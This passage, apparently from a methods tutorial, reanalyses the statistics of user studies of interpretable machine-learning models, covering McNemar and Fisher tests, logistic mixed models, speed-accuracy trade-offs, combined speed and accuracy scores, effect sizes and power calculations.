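Slack and colleagues showed each participant a decision tree, a regression model and a neural network in random order, and asked about an original input and then an altered one for each model. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had made a full effort.

| Correct answers of 930 | Tree | Regression | Network |
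| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Altered input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Slack and colleagues compared the models with Fisher's test, which treats the 930 people as if they were a different group for each model. McNemar's test would have suited the design better, but it requires knowing how many people were right with one model and wrong with the other, and the paper gives only totals. These totals still limit what the result of McNemar's test could be.

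For the tree and the regression on the original input, $b - c$ is 717 − 592 = 125. At least 717 + 592 − 930 = 379 people must have been right with both, so at most 338 were right only with the tree and 213 only with the regression. The smallest possible statistic is

$$\frac{125^2}{338 + 213} \approx 28$$

This is significant however the answers were paired, even after correction for the study's many tests. People really did simulate the trees more accurately.

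For the regression and the network, the difference is only 36 people. By the same reasoning, $b + c$ lies between 36 and 712, and McNemar's statistic lies between 1.8 and 36. A statistic of 1.8 would be unremarkable, while 36 would be overwhelming evidence of a difference. The researchers found no evidence that regression was easier to simulate, based on a one-sided p-value of 1.3. This value exceeds 1 because they multiplied every p-value by 28 to correct for multiple tests, and the original was about 0.046.

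The pairing would matter if people who were right with one model tended to be right with the other. If success with the two models were unrelated, about 354 people would be right with both, and the statistic would be 2.9. For the statistic to pass 3.84, at least 406 people would have to be right with both, a correlation of about 0.24. For the result to stay significant after the 28-fold correction, about 508 people would have to be right with both, a correlation of 0.7.

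In the table, the correlation between a person's two answers about the same model was 0.24 for trees, 0.26 for regressions and 0.17 for networks. If answers about different models were similarly correlated, McNemar's test would be close to the significance threshold before correction and far from significant after it. The null result would then probably hold under the researchers' own correction, but this can't be confirmed from the published totals.

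### How a correction separated two verdicts about neural networks

Slack and colleagues also tested each model against a chance level of 50%. For the original input, they reported "strong support" for the simulatability of all three models, including the network. The p-value for the network's 556 correct answers is tiny, but guessing would have produced about 465. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, only 182 people, about a fifth, knew it. Others may have understood the method but made an arithmetic mistake, so 182 is not an exact count of those who understood. A large study can show that accuracy is above chance without showing that most people can do the task.

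The network's 499 correct answers on the altered input gave a corrected p-value of 0.78. Because their definition of local interpretability requires success at both tasks, the researchers concluded that neural networks are not locally interpretable. Without the 28-fold correction, the p-value is about 0.03, and the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 50.4% to 56.9%. With the correction, a model needed about 514 correct answers, or 55%, to pass. The network passed one task with 60% and failed the other with 54%, so a difference of 57 answers separated "strong support" from no support. Even a non-significant result would not have shown that people were guessing.

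The totals contain stronger evidence that people understood something about the networks. A person can get the altered input wrong because they started from a wrong answer to the original one. Someone who was right on both questions, or wrong on both, correctly judged whether the output would change. For the network, 337 people were right on both and 212 were wrong on both, a total of 549 out of 930, or 59%. Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that the output changed half the time, so always answering "no change" would score 50%. The p-value is below 0.000001 before correction and remains far below 0.05 after it. This analysis was done after the fact and the effect is modest, but the result doesn't fit with everyone guessing.

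There is better evidence that networks were harder than regressions. On both tasks together, 425 people succeeded with the regression and 337 with the network. McNemar's statistic is at least 10.2 however the results are paired, so the p-value is at most about 0.04 after the 28-fold correction. The ranking of the three models is therefore sound for this combined measure, but the results don't support a sharp line between interpretable regressions and uninterpretable networks.

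### Why percentages mislead near 0 and 100

Most studies ask each person several questions. The obvious approach is to calculate the percentage each person got right and compare the averages with a t-test, or with an analysis of variance if there are more than two conditions. This works reasonably well in the middle of the scale, but near 0% or 100% the scores vary less and their distribution becomes lopsided. With 16 questions, chance alone gives a person's score a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points if their true accuracy is 50%, but only 5.4 if it is 95%.

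An interval based on a bell curve can also include impossible values. *Mirror symmetry and aging* gives the example of a mean accuracy of 90% with an interval from 65% to 115%.

A more serious problem is that the same gain in percentage points means different things at different starting accuracies. Suppose an explanation raises novices from 60% to 70% and experts from 90% to 95%. Novices gain more percentage points, but they cut their errors by only a quarter, while experts cut theirs by half. The odds of a correct answer, $p/(1-p)$, rise by a factor of 1.6 for novices and 2.1 for experts. Which group benefits more can therefore depend on the scale, as it can when response times are compared in seconds or as ratios.

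A logistic mixed-effects model works with the logarithm of the odds. In the notation used earlier for response times, the probability $p_{pi}$ that participant $p$ answers item $i$ correctly follows

$$\ln\frac{p_{pi}}{1-p_{pi}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{pi} + P_{0p} + I_{0i} + (P_{1p} + I_{1i})\,x_{pi}$$

There is no separate noise term, because the probability of a correct answer determines how much the answers vary. With $x$ again −½ for the tree and ½ for the linear model, a $\beta_0$ of 1 and a $\beta_1$ of −0.8 mean that a typical person answers 80% of typical questions correctly with the tree and 65% with the linear model. The odds ratio is $e^{-0.8}$, or 0.45.

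The effect on a typical person's accuracy differs from the effect on average accuracy across people. If people's intercepts have a standard deviation of 1.5 and items don't vary, average accuracy in this example is about 74% with the tree and 61% with the linear model, a gap of 13 points compared with 16 for a typical person. Readers usually understand percentages better than odds ratios, so papers should convert the results back to percentages and state which of the two effects they report.

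*Flexibility in data interpretation* used a mixed model of this kind. Its participants answered 16 questions for each combination of three tasks and three data formats. Accuracy was 74%, 69% and 63% on the three tasks, all above chance (50%). The overall effect of format was not significant (p = 0.056), but format interacted with task (p < 0.001), so no format was best for all three tasks.

In a small study, everyone may answer every question correctly in one condition. A logistic model's estimated odds for that condition then become infinite, and the usual standard errors are useless. The standard model also allows accuracy to fall towards 0%, but guessing keeps it near 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the model fits poorly when many people guess.

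A mean can also mislead when scores form two groups. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave people 30 questions and one of several types of explanation, with a median of 10 people per condition. In one condition set, some scores clustered near 30 and others near 15, the score expected from guessing, so a mean of 22 would describe almost nobody. The number of people who beat guessing, for example by scoring at least 21, is a better summary, and Fisher's test can compare those numbers between conditions.

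Nofshin and colleagues repeated their comparisons using only the top-scoring half of participants in each condition. Of the 17 differences between explanations that simulated users had predicted, 7 appeared among all participants and 13 among the top halves. However, the best five of ten people are not a random sample, so a standard error calculated from their scores is too small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of a top half varies between studies about 1.4 times as much as that standard error suggests. The extra findings are therefore weaker evidence than their p-values imply.

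### How time pressure moves an effect

People can usually answer faster by accepting more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Two participants with the same understanding can have quite different response times if only one of them checks their answers. Instructions, payment and timers influence this choice and can determine whether a difference between conditions appears in speed or in accuracy.

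In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. Some participants had no help. Others saw an AI's recommendation before answering, saw it after giving a first answer, or received a random mix of these. On-screen timers created time pressure, although people could still answer after the recommended 60 seconds. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

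In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Accuracy differed significantly between the three kinds of AI help only with timers (p = 0.003, against 0.33 without them). But people who had worked with timers stayed fast in later blocks without them. This carry-over effect made the two settings harder to compare, so the second experiment assigned each of 316 people to one setting for 20 minutes.

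| Second experiment | Score, no timer | Seconds, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, timer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | 0.51 | 44 |
| AI before answering | 0.77 | 76 | 0.74 | 41 |
| AI after a first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 0.76 | 55 |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 0.73 | 54 |

In the second experiment, the kinds of help differed significantly in response time under time pressure (p = 0.007) but not in accuracy (p = 0.45). Without timers, they did not differ significantly in either measure. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have found an effect of AI help in the first experiment but missed the effect on response time in the second.

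Swaroop and colleagues conclude that time pressure changed how the kinds of AI help compare. Supporting this requires comparing the difference with timers to the difference without them; it isn't enough that the first is significant and the second isn't. Without timers, participants were 3 seconds faster when AI help came before they answered than when it came afterwards. With timers, they were 14 seconds faster. The published standard errors imply that this 11-second change has a standard error of about 8.6 seconds and a p-value of about 0.2. As a percentage, the advantage grew from 4% to 25%, and the p-value for that change is about 0.04. The evidence is suggestive, but its strength depends on whether the change is measured in seconds or percentages.

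Some of the speed also came from relying on the AI rather than from better understanding. When people got help before answering, overreliance, which is how often they gave the same answer as the AI when its answer was wrong or inferior, rose from 41% to 59% under pressure. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 0.70 on average, almost as high as the participants' 0.74. When participants can see an AI's answer, the score from copying it is a more useful baseline than the score from guessing.

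### Combining speed and accuracy in one score

When one condition is faster and another more accurate, researchers may want a single score that combines speed and accuracy. The drift-diffusion model describes how the two are related. It assumes that a person collects noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The drift rate $v$ is how quickly evidence builds up in favour of the right answer, and $a$ is the distance between the boundaries. A model that is easier to understand should raise the drift rate, which makes people faster and more accurate. Greater caution moves the boundaries apart, which makes people slower but more accurate.

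If the process starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise is set to 1, the probability of a correct answer and the mean response time are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-av}} \qquad T = t_0 + \frac{a}{2v}(2P-1)$$

where $t_0$ is the time for reading and clicking. In the following invented example, three groups have the same ability ($v$ = 0.144, $t_0$ = 10 seconds) and differ only in caution. A score that removed the trade-off would be equal for all three.

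| | Hasty | Moderate | Careful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Mean time (seconds) | 12 | 30 | 52 |
| Inverse efficiency (seconds, lower is better) | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| Balanced integration (higher is better) | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Information transfer (bits per minute, higher is better) | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The **inverse efficiency score** divides the mean time of correct answers by the share of correct answers, so lower is better. In this example, it strongly favours the hasty group. In the alien experiment, when people had no AI help, dividing the mean time by the mean score gives 130 seconds without timers and 86 seconds with them. The lower figure would suggest that time pressure improved performance, but the mean score fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

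*Combining speed and accuracy in cognitive psychology* (Bruyer and Brysbaert, 2011) found that the inverse efficiency score also adds noise. It used data on how quickly and accurately people recognised 38,335 French words. How common a word is explained 33% of the variation in response times but only 12% of the variation in the score. The two measures performed equally well only for words with at least 90% accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the score is 1.7 times the response time, so a few lucky guesses can change it a lot. Bruyer and Brysbaert advise against using the score below 90% accuracy, which rules it out for most of the simulation tasks described here. Townsend and Ashby, who invented the score, had warned against using it when there is a speed-accuracy trade-off.

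The **balanced integration score** converts accuracy and response time into standard deviations from their overall means, then subtracts the response-time value from the accuracy value. The Psychonomic Society's *How accurate does the tortoise have to be to beat the hare?* explains that this cancels much of the trade-off between speed and accuracy and replaces two tests with one. In the invented example, the score varies little and isn't consistently higher for either haste or caution. But each person's score depends on who else is in the study, since adding a very slow group changes the standard deviation, so researchers cannot compare scores across studies. The score also gives speed and accuracy equal weight, which may not suit the real task.

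The **information transfer rate** comes from Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*. It divides the mutual information between people's answers and a model's predictions by the average response time. Mutual information measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. For two equally common labels and equally common errors in both directions, it is

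$$I = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

It is 0 bits when people agree with the model half the time and 1 bit when they always agree.

Schmidt and Biessmann asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with or without highlighted words that explained a model's prediction. The better kind of highlighting raised accuracy from 78.0% to 84.5% and cut the average time from 8.9 to 6.7 seconds. The information transfer rate rose from 0.020 to 0.072 bits per second, an increase of 260%.

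The percentage sounds much larger than the changes behind it. The rates correspond to a rise in agreement with the model from roughly 74% to 88%, with judgements taking about three-quarters of the time. When answers were scored against the true labels instead of the model's predictions, the rate rose by 113%, which Schmidt and Biessmann describe as more than doubling productivity. Correct judgements per minute, a measure closer to what an employer would call productivity, rose from 5.3 to 7.6, or 45%. Highlighting clearly helped, but bits grow faster than correct answers as accuracy rises from near chance. Agreement with the model also rose more than agreement with the true labels, which the researchers took as a sign that people trusted the model too much.

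The information transfer rate can also reward the wrong behaviour. Someone who always gives the opposite of the right answer scores a full bit per answer, the same as someone who is always right. In small samples, guessers also appear to transmit information, because the estimate cannot be negative. With 20 yes-or-no answers, guessing produces an average estimate of about 0.036 bits per answer, slightly more than the true value for people who are right 60% of the time. Guessing faster raises the rate further.

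Units can differ between studies too. *More Than Words* (2021) used the same measure with true labels in another user study, but calculated it with a standard software function that uses natural logarithms. Its values are therefore 0.69 times what they would be in bits, and are not directly comparable with Schmidt and Biessmann's figures.

Instead of using these scores, researchers could fit the drift-diffusion model itself and compare drift rates. To estimate $v$, $a$ and $t_0$, they would need the spread of the response times as well as accuracy and mean time, and usually many answers per person. The model suits quick decisions between two options. Following a decision tree for 40 seconds involves a sequence of steps, and a person may misread one, start again, or give up and guess. A drift rate estimated from such a task would be hard to interpret, especially with eight questions per person.

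If one condition is both faster and more accurate, no combined score is necessary. If the two measures conflict, the choice depends on how much time it is worth spending to avoid a mistake. Under time pressure, participants took 14 seconds longer and scored 0.02 higher when AI help came after their first answer rather than before it. At face value, the extra time is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than 14/0.02 = 700 seconds. The difference in score is uncertain, and at the upper end of its 95% interval the threshold would be about 220 seconds. Someone checking film reviews would probably choose the faster option, but a doctor might not.

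## Effect sizes and how many participants are needed

An **effect size** measures how large a difference is. A p-value doesn't show this on its own, because it depends on both the size of the difference and the number of participants. Researchers also need effect sizes to plan a study, because smaller differences take more participants to detect.

### Effect sizes for response times

The simplest effect sizes for response times are the difference in seconds and the ratio. For the six invented participants who used a tree and a linear model, these were 9 seconds and 1.26.

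**Cohen's d** divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation. For two separate groups of equal size it is

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}$$

If the twelve invented times had come from twelve different people, the denominator would be 13.9 seconds and $d$ would be 0.65. The paired version, $d_z$, divides the same 9-second difference by the standard deviation of the individual participants' differences between conditions. That standard deviation is 5.4 seconds, so $d_z$ is 1.65.

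When both conditions have the same standard deviation, the two versions are related by

$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. They are equal when $r$ is 0.5, and $d_z$ is larger when $r$ is higher. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives an example with ten ratings of one film and ten of another. If the ratings came from 20 people, $d$ is 1.13, and a new study would need 44 people for a 95% chance of a significant result. If ten people each rated both films, $d_z$ is 1.50 and the new study would need 8. The films differ by one point on a ten-point scale either way.

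Researchers need $d_z$ to plan a within-subjects study. Lakens generally prefers $d_{av}$ for comparing results across designs. It is the mean difference divided by the average of the two conditions' standard deviations, which is 0.66 for the invented participants. The $d$ calculated from a sample also tends to be slightly too large. Hedges' correction multiplies it by $1 - 3/(4N-9)$, where $N$ is the total number of people. For twelve people, this factor is 0.92.

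Many papers follow the statistician Jacob Cohen in calling a $d$ of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens considers these labels arbitrary and prefers to compare an effect with others in the same literature and explain its practical consequences.

### Effect sizes for accuracy

For accuracy, the usual choices are the difference in percentage points and the odds ratio. In the study by Mutahar and Miller, people predicted an image classifier's output correctly 62.8% of the time with a linear explanation and 74.7% with a tree. The difference is 11.9 points, and the odds ratio is

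$$\frac{0.747/0.253}{0.628/0.372} \approx 1.75$$

The standard deviations between people were 23 and 24 points, so $d$ is about 0.5. If scores followed a bell curve, a random person with the tree would outscore a random person with the linear explanation about 64% of the time. If the 70 participants were split evenly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 23 points, so the true advantage could be negligible or very large.

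The gap in percentage points also depends on how easy it is to guess the answer. Suppose people know the answer 40% of the time with one model and 60% with another, and otherwise guess. With four options per question, their accuracy is 55% and 70%, a gap of 15 points. With two options, it is 70% and 80%, a gap of 10 points. The odds ratio also falls, from 1.9 to 1.7.

### The same 16 milliseconds, very different values of d

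Cohen's $d$ depends on how many questions each person answers, which limits its use for comparing studies. Brysbaert and Stevens showed this with the word-recognition experiment in which a matching prime made people 16 milliseconds faster. They computed $d$ from each participant's average times, varying how many of the 420 words they included.

| What the analysis compares | d |
| --- | --- |
| Single trials | 0.09 |
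| Participant averages, 20 words | 0.19 |
| Participant averages, 80 words | 0.39 |
| Participant averages, 420 words | 0.87 |

By Cohen's labels, the same effect ranges from less than small to large. Averaging more trials removes noise from each person's score, which shrinks the standard deviation that $d$ divides by. In the notation used earlier for the parts of a response time, and leaving items aside, a true difference of $\delta$ gives

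$$d_z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\tau_P^2 + 2\sigma_E^2/k}}$$

with $k$ trials per person in each condition. For separate groups, $\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_E^2/k$ replaces the expression under the root. In the invented 40-second task ($\sigma_P$ = 10, $\tau_P$ = 4 and $\sigma_E$ = 12 seconds), a true difference of 5 seconds gives these values:

| Questions per model | Paired d | Two-group d |
| --- | --- | --- |
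| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The two-group $d$ changes less because lasting differences between people make up most of its denominator. Using $d_{av}$ makes effect sizes comparable across the two designs, but $d_{av}$ still depends on the number of questions.

This affects reviews that combine many studies. Wen and van Heuven (2017), in *Non-cognate translation priming in masked priming lexical decision experiments*, calculated $d$ as $t/\sqrt{n}$ from tests on participant averages. Brysbaert and Stevens point out that the review's seemingly large average of 0.86 for one type of priming applies only to studies with similar numbers of words.

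The same problem affects accuracy. If Mutahar and Miller's scores come from six questions per person, chance in individual answers accounts for well over half of the variance in scores. With 24 similar questions per person, the same 11.9-point difference would give a $d$ of about 0.7 instead of 0.5.

Seconds are the best unit for comparing studies that use the same task, and ratios are better when one task takes much longer than another. Percentage points are comparable when the questions have the same number of options and similar difficulty. Values of $d$ are comparable only if the studies also share a design and a similar number of questions per person, or if they all use the single-trial version, which divides by the total spread of individual answers. If a paper reports means, standard deviations and the number of questions, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

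### How many people two groups need

**Power** is the probability that a study finds a significant result if a true effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a 20% risk of missing the effect. Lakens explains that accepting this risk alongside a 5% risk of a false positive treats a false positive as four times as serious as a missed effect.

Suppose the true difference between two models is $\Delta$ seconds, and each model has its own group of $n$ people with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary around $\Delta$, and 80% of them are no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. Power is therefore 80% when $\Delta$ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

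$$\Delta = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Halving the difference quadruples the number of people. For 90% power, 21 replaces 15.7.

In the 2018 crowd pilot by Lage and colleagues, the standard deviations were about 17 and 11 seconds. Averaging the variances and taking the square root gives a $\sigma$ of 14.6. The last column shows the power of the pilot, which had groups of 33 and 24 people.

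| True difference | People per group for 80% power | Power of the pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 370 | 12% |
| 5 seconds | 134 | 26% |
| 10 seconds | 34 | 75% |

An exact calculation with the t-distribution adds about one person per group. If the pilot's published ranges were really 95% intervals, about a quarter as many people would be enough.

The team paid each worker $2, so detecting a 3-second difference between two trees, with 370 workers per tree, would cost $1,480 before fees. Testing ten trees with groups of that size would cost $7,400, over seven times the estimate that had already discouraged the team.

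The 2019 decision-set experiments give some idea of which differences are realistic. Lage and colleagues found that each extra concept added 6 seconds to response times, and each extra line in a set of rules added about 1 second. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions. Two similar models could easily differ by only a few seconds, while differences above 10 seconds may require a change as large as a different kind of question. If response times vary as much as they did in the pilot, detecting the 1-second effect of an extra line would take more than 3,300 people per group.

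### What a within-subjects design saves

When everyone sees both models, the relevant spread is that of the differences, whose variance is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$ if both conditions have the same spread. The total number of people is then

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2(1-r)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between a person's average times with the two models. The crowd pilot provides no estimate of $r$ because each worker saw only one tree, so the table uses the pilot's spread and two assumed values of $r$.

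| True difference | Two groups, total | Within-subjects, r = 0.5 | Within-subjects, r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 740 | 185 | 74 |
| 5 seconds | 268 | 67 | 27 |
| 10 seconds | 68 | 17 | 7 |

The exact paired t-test needs about two more people than the formula gives. Even with a correlation of 0.8, nine people would therefore be just enough to detect a 10-second difference, which is a third of the average response time in the crowd pilot. The larger laboratory group in 2018 had nine people, so it isn't surprising that the team found no significant differences there. Their laboratory participants may have been more alike than the crowd workers, which would make a difference easier to detect.

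Overestimating the correlation can leave a study with too little power. If researchers recruit 27 people to detect a 5-second difference, expecting a correlation of 0.8, but it is actually 0.5, their power is about 43% instead of 80%. The correlation also depends on the number of questions, since averages over more questions are less noisy. A correlation from a study with 40 questions per model is therefore too high to use when planning a study with four.

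These formulas also leave out variation between items, which extra participants don't reduce. In the invented 40-second task with eight items, this variation alone gives a standard error of about 1.1 seconds. If the result is meant to apply to new items as well, no number of participants could then give 80% power to detect a difference much below 3 seconds. Brysbaert and Stevens warn that the required number of participants rises to infinity when a study has too few items, and that the required number of items does the same when it has too few participants.

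### Power by simulation

Few formulas cover studies with both participants and items, and real studies also have skewed times, timeouts and excluded answers. Researchers can instead generate artificial data and count how often their planned test succeeds. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe a general procedure. For a study of response times, it would work like this:

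1. Choose a true difference, the numbers of participants and items, and the spread of each part of a response time.
2. Draw a general speed and a personal effect for each participant, and a difficulty and an effect for each item. Add random noise to every trial.
3. Run the planned analysis on these data, including any exclusions, and record whether it finds a significant difference in the right direction.
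4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The share of successes is the power.

A power estimate of 80% from 1,000 simulated repetitions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The inputs to the simulation are much less certain, so Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of plausible input values.

The R package simr automates the procedure for mixed-effects models fitted with lme4. Brysbaert and Stevens used it on random samples from the word-recognition data, with the following power for the 16-millisecond effect:

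| | 20 people | 40 people | 60 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 words | 17% | 25% | 32% |
| 40 words | 21% | 41% | 51% |
| 100 words | 41% | 70% | 84% |

These figures are probably too low. With 60 people and 100 words, the reported variances imply a power of about 97%, not 84%. The simulation program fitted a model to each random sample and then simulated data from that fit, so the "true" effect in each simulation was the sample's own estimate, not 16 milliseconds. When power is near 100%, underestimates of the effect lower it more than overestimates can raise it. This alone would lower average power from 97% to about 91%. Researchers who use simr can avoid the problem by setting the effect themselves.

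Adding conditions can also reduce power. Brysbaert and Stevens added a third kind of prime, with an effect between those of the other two, but kept 40 people and 78 words. Estimated power fell from 80% to 75%. It rose to 83% when they used 117 words, which restored the number of trials per condition. A study that adds a third model should therefore also add questions or people.

### Why 1,600 trials is not a general rule

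Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 1,600 trials per condition, such as 40 people each answering 40 items per condition. That figure comes from their analysis of inverse response times. With untransformed times, they needed about 3,000. They prefer the larger number because they usually interpret an effect only if it is significant on both scales. Only one of the recent priming studies they checked, drawn from ten articles, reached 1,600.

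The advice is for effects of about 15 milliseconds in tasks that take about 600. Such an effect is 2 to 3% of the response time, and the same percentage of a 30-second task would be less than a second. Researchers comparing models usually look for larger relative differences, which need fewer trials. But slower tasks also have larger standard deviations, so researchers have to work out the numbers for their own task.

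The priming effect also varied little across people and words, so it made little difference whether the 1,600 trials came from many people or from many words. That may not hold when people have to follow a model. The table shows three ways to collect 1,600 trials per condition in the invented 40-second task with a within-subjects design.

| People | Items | Smallest difference with 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
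| 200 | 8 | 3.3 seconds |
| 40 | 40 | 2.5 seconds |
| 5 | 320 | 5.2 seconds |

The figures for 8 items and for 5 people are slightly optimistic because they ignore small-sample corrections. A study with 20 people and 8 items has only 160 trials per condition, but it can detect a difference of 5.4 seconds, almost as small as a study with 5 people and 320 items can detect.

Time also limits how many questions each person can answer. Someone can judge 80 words in a few minutes, but 80 questions of 30 seconds each take 40 minutes, and people get tired. A study of models will usually need more people and fewer questions per person.

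The 1,600-trial rule also assumes that the same items appear in every condition. For conditions with different items, Brysbaert and Stevens cite an analysis of a large word-recognition study, in which detecting a 20-millisecond difference with 80% power required 40 participants, 160 common words and 160 rare words, or 6,400 trials per condition.

### Estimates for studies of AI systems

Card and colleagues reviewed 41 papers from one 2019 conference that used people to evaluate language systems. The most common design had three workers rate each of about 100 texts. Simulations based on several larger data sets suggested that this design had less than 80% power unless two systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when ratings varied little, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 texts took ten or more workers per text. These figures describe older systems and rating tasks,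 so the sample sizes don't carry over to timed questions about a model, but the simulation method is still useful.

In *OpenHEXAI*, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 371 people make 20 decisions each, about either credit risk or whether a released prisoner would reoffend. Participants saw the facts alone, the facts with an AI prediction, or a prediction with one of four kinds of explanation, which made six conditions per data set. The researchers calculated that detecting the differences in accuracy between the six conditions with 80% power would require a sample of 154 for credit and 22,395 for reoffending. They warn that other studies can't use these numbers directly.

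The standard errors of accuracy were about 2 percentage points in both data sets, although the paper concludes that the reoffending data give "much noisier results". The effect was larger in the credit data, where accuracy ranged from 50% to 76% across conditions, compared with 53% to 58% for reoffending. The six reoffending scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, about what chance alone would produce with standard errors of 2 points. The explanations may have made no difference for reoffending, in which case no sample would be large enough to detect an effect.

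The figure of 22,395 is also hard to reproduce. A standard calculation from the six reoffending scores, taken at face value, gives about 8,200 answers, or 410 people with 20 answers each. Allowing for moderate differences in ability between people might raise this to 650 people. The difference between the two data sets shows that the required sample can vary enormously between tasks, but the exact numbers are a poor basis for planning a study.

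### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

A power calculation requires a target difference, but nobody knows the true difference in advance. A better target is the **smallest effect of interest**, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, which researchers choose before they see the data. As Lakens points out in *Sample Size Justification*, the goal is not to have enough power for the true effect.

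For example, a bank might decide that switching to a new model is worthwhile only if it saves at least 50 minutes per 1,000 loan decisions, or 3 seconds per decision. If response times vary as much as they did in the crowd pilot, a study would need 370 people per group to detect that difference with 80% power. Power will be higher if the true difference is larger. The study may miss a smaller difference, but the bank would not switch for a saving that small.

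A significant result in this study would still show only that the difference is not zero. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* covers minimum-effect tests, which check whether the difference is large enough to matter. These tests need many more people. If the true difference is 5 seconds, about 134 people per group are enough to show that it isn't zero. Showing that it exceeds 3 seconds takes about 830 per group, because the study has to detect the 2-second gap between 3 and 5.

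*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether automatic scores for explanations match people's opinions of them. The study collected ratings from 167 people, but the unit of analysis was the explanation, and each data set had only 25 or 30. More participants would have made each explanation's average rating more precise without adding any explanations.

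Liedeker and colleagues report 80% power to detect correlations of 0.50 or more. They argue that this is enough for a first study, because an automatic score would have to correlate strongly with human judgment to replace it, and correlations below 0.30 would be of little practical use.

This is good practice, but the samples are too small to detect weaker correlations reliably. The power to detect a correlation of 0.50 is about 81% with 30 explanations and 73% with 25. For a correlation of 0.40, which their argument doesn't rule out as useful, it is at most 60%. Reaching 80% power for a correlation of 0.30 would take about 85 explanations per data set, as many as the three data sets had combined.

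### Why pilot estimates mislead

Researchers often run a small pilot and plan the main study around the difference they find. In the crowd pilot, the difference between the two trees was 0.68 seconds, and detecting a difference of that size would take about 7,200 people per group. But the 95% interval included differences as large as 8 seconds, for which 52 people per group would be enough, so the pilot was too small to show which sample size was reasonable.

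Even a significant result can leave the effect size, and therefore the required sample size, very uncertain. In Lakens's film example, $d$ is 1.13, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 2.06. Reaching 95% power would take 44 people in total if the true effect matched the point estimate, about 2,000 if it were at the low end of the interval, and about 16 if it were at the high end.

Pilots that lead to a main study tend to overestimate the effect, because a disappointing pilot often ends the project. Published effects are also biased upward, since journals favour significant results. Brysbaert and Stevens therefore advise against planning around them and suggest assuming a $d$ of 0.4 or 0.3. A $d$ of 0.4 requires 99 people per group, or 51 in a within-subjects study, and a $d$ of 0.3 requires 175 per group, or 89 within subjects. However, the difference in seconds that a default $d$ represents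 depends on how many questions people answer, a problem Brysbaert and Stevens identified themselves.

Pilots are better for estimating spread, though this also takes more than a handful of people. If times follow a bell curve, a pilot with 57 people in two groups estimates the standard deviation to within about 20%, so the estimate of 134 people per group to detect a 5-second difference could be anywhere from 95 to 200. With only ten people in a single group, the true standard deviation could be 1.8 times the estimate, and the study would need more than three times as many people as planned. Skewed times add to the uncertainty.

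### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, some researchers calculate the power their study would have had if the true effect were the one they observed. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) found articles in 19 journals that recommended calculating power after an experiment. They showed that this "observed power" adds nothing to the p-value, because each can be calculated from the other.

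If the observed difference is $z$ standard errors from zero, its observed power is very nearly the probability that a standard bell-curve value exceeds $1.96 - |z|$. When $p$ is 0.05, $|z|$ is 1.96 and the observed power is about 50%. A p-value of 0.20 corresponds to about 25%, and the crowd pilot's p-value of 0.86 to about 5%. Because a non-significant result in this kind of test always has low observed power, low observed power can't explain why the result was not significant.

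The calculation can also lead to backward conclusions. People who use it usually reason that if a test had high power and still found no significant difference, there is probably no difference. By that reasoning, a study with a p-value of 0.08 and an observed power of 42% would be stronger evidence for no difference than the pilot, even though the study's data fit the assumption of no difference less well than the pilot's do.

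Calculating power for some other difference after the study has a similar flaw. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, the estimate is 2 with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The data don't rule out a true effect of 4, which lies inside the interval, even though the study had 97% power to detect it. Similarly, the pilot's 26% power to detect a 5-second difference shows that its design was weak, but only its interval of −7 to +8 seconds shows which differences are compatible with its results.

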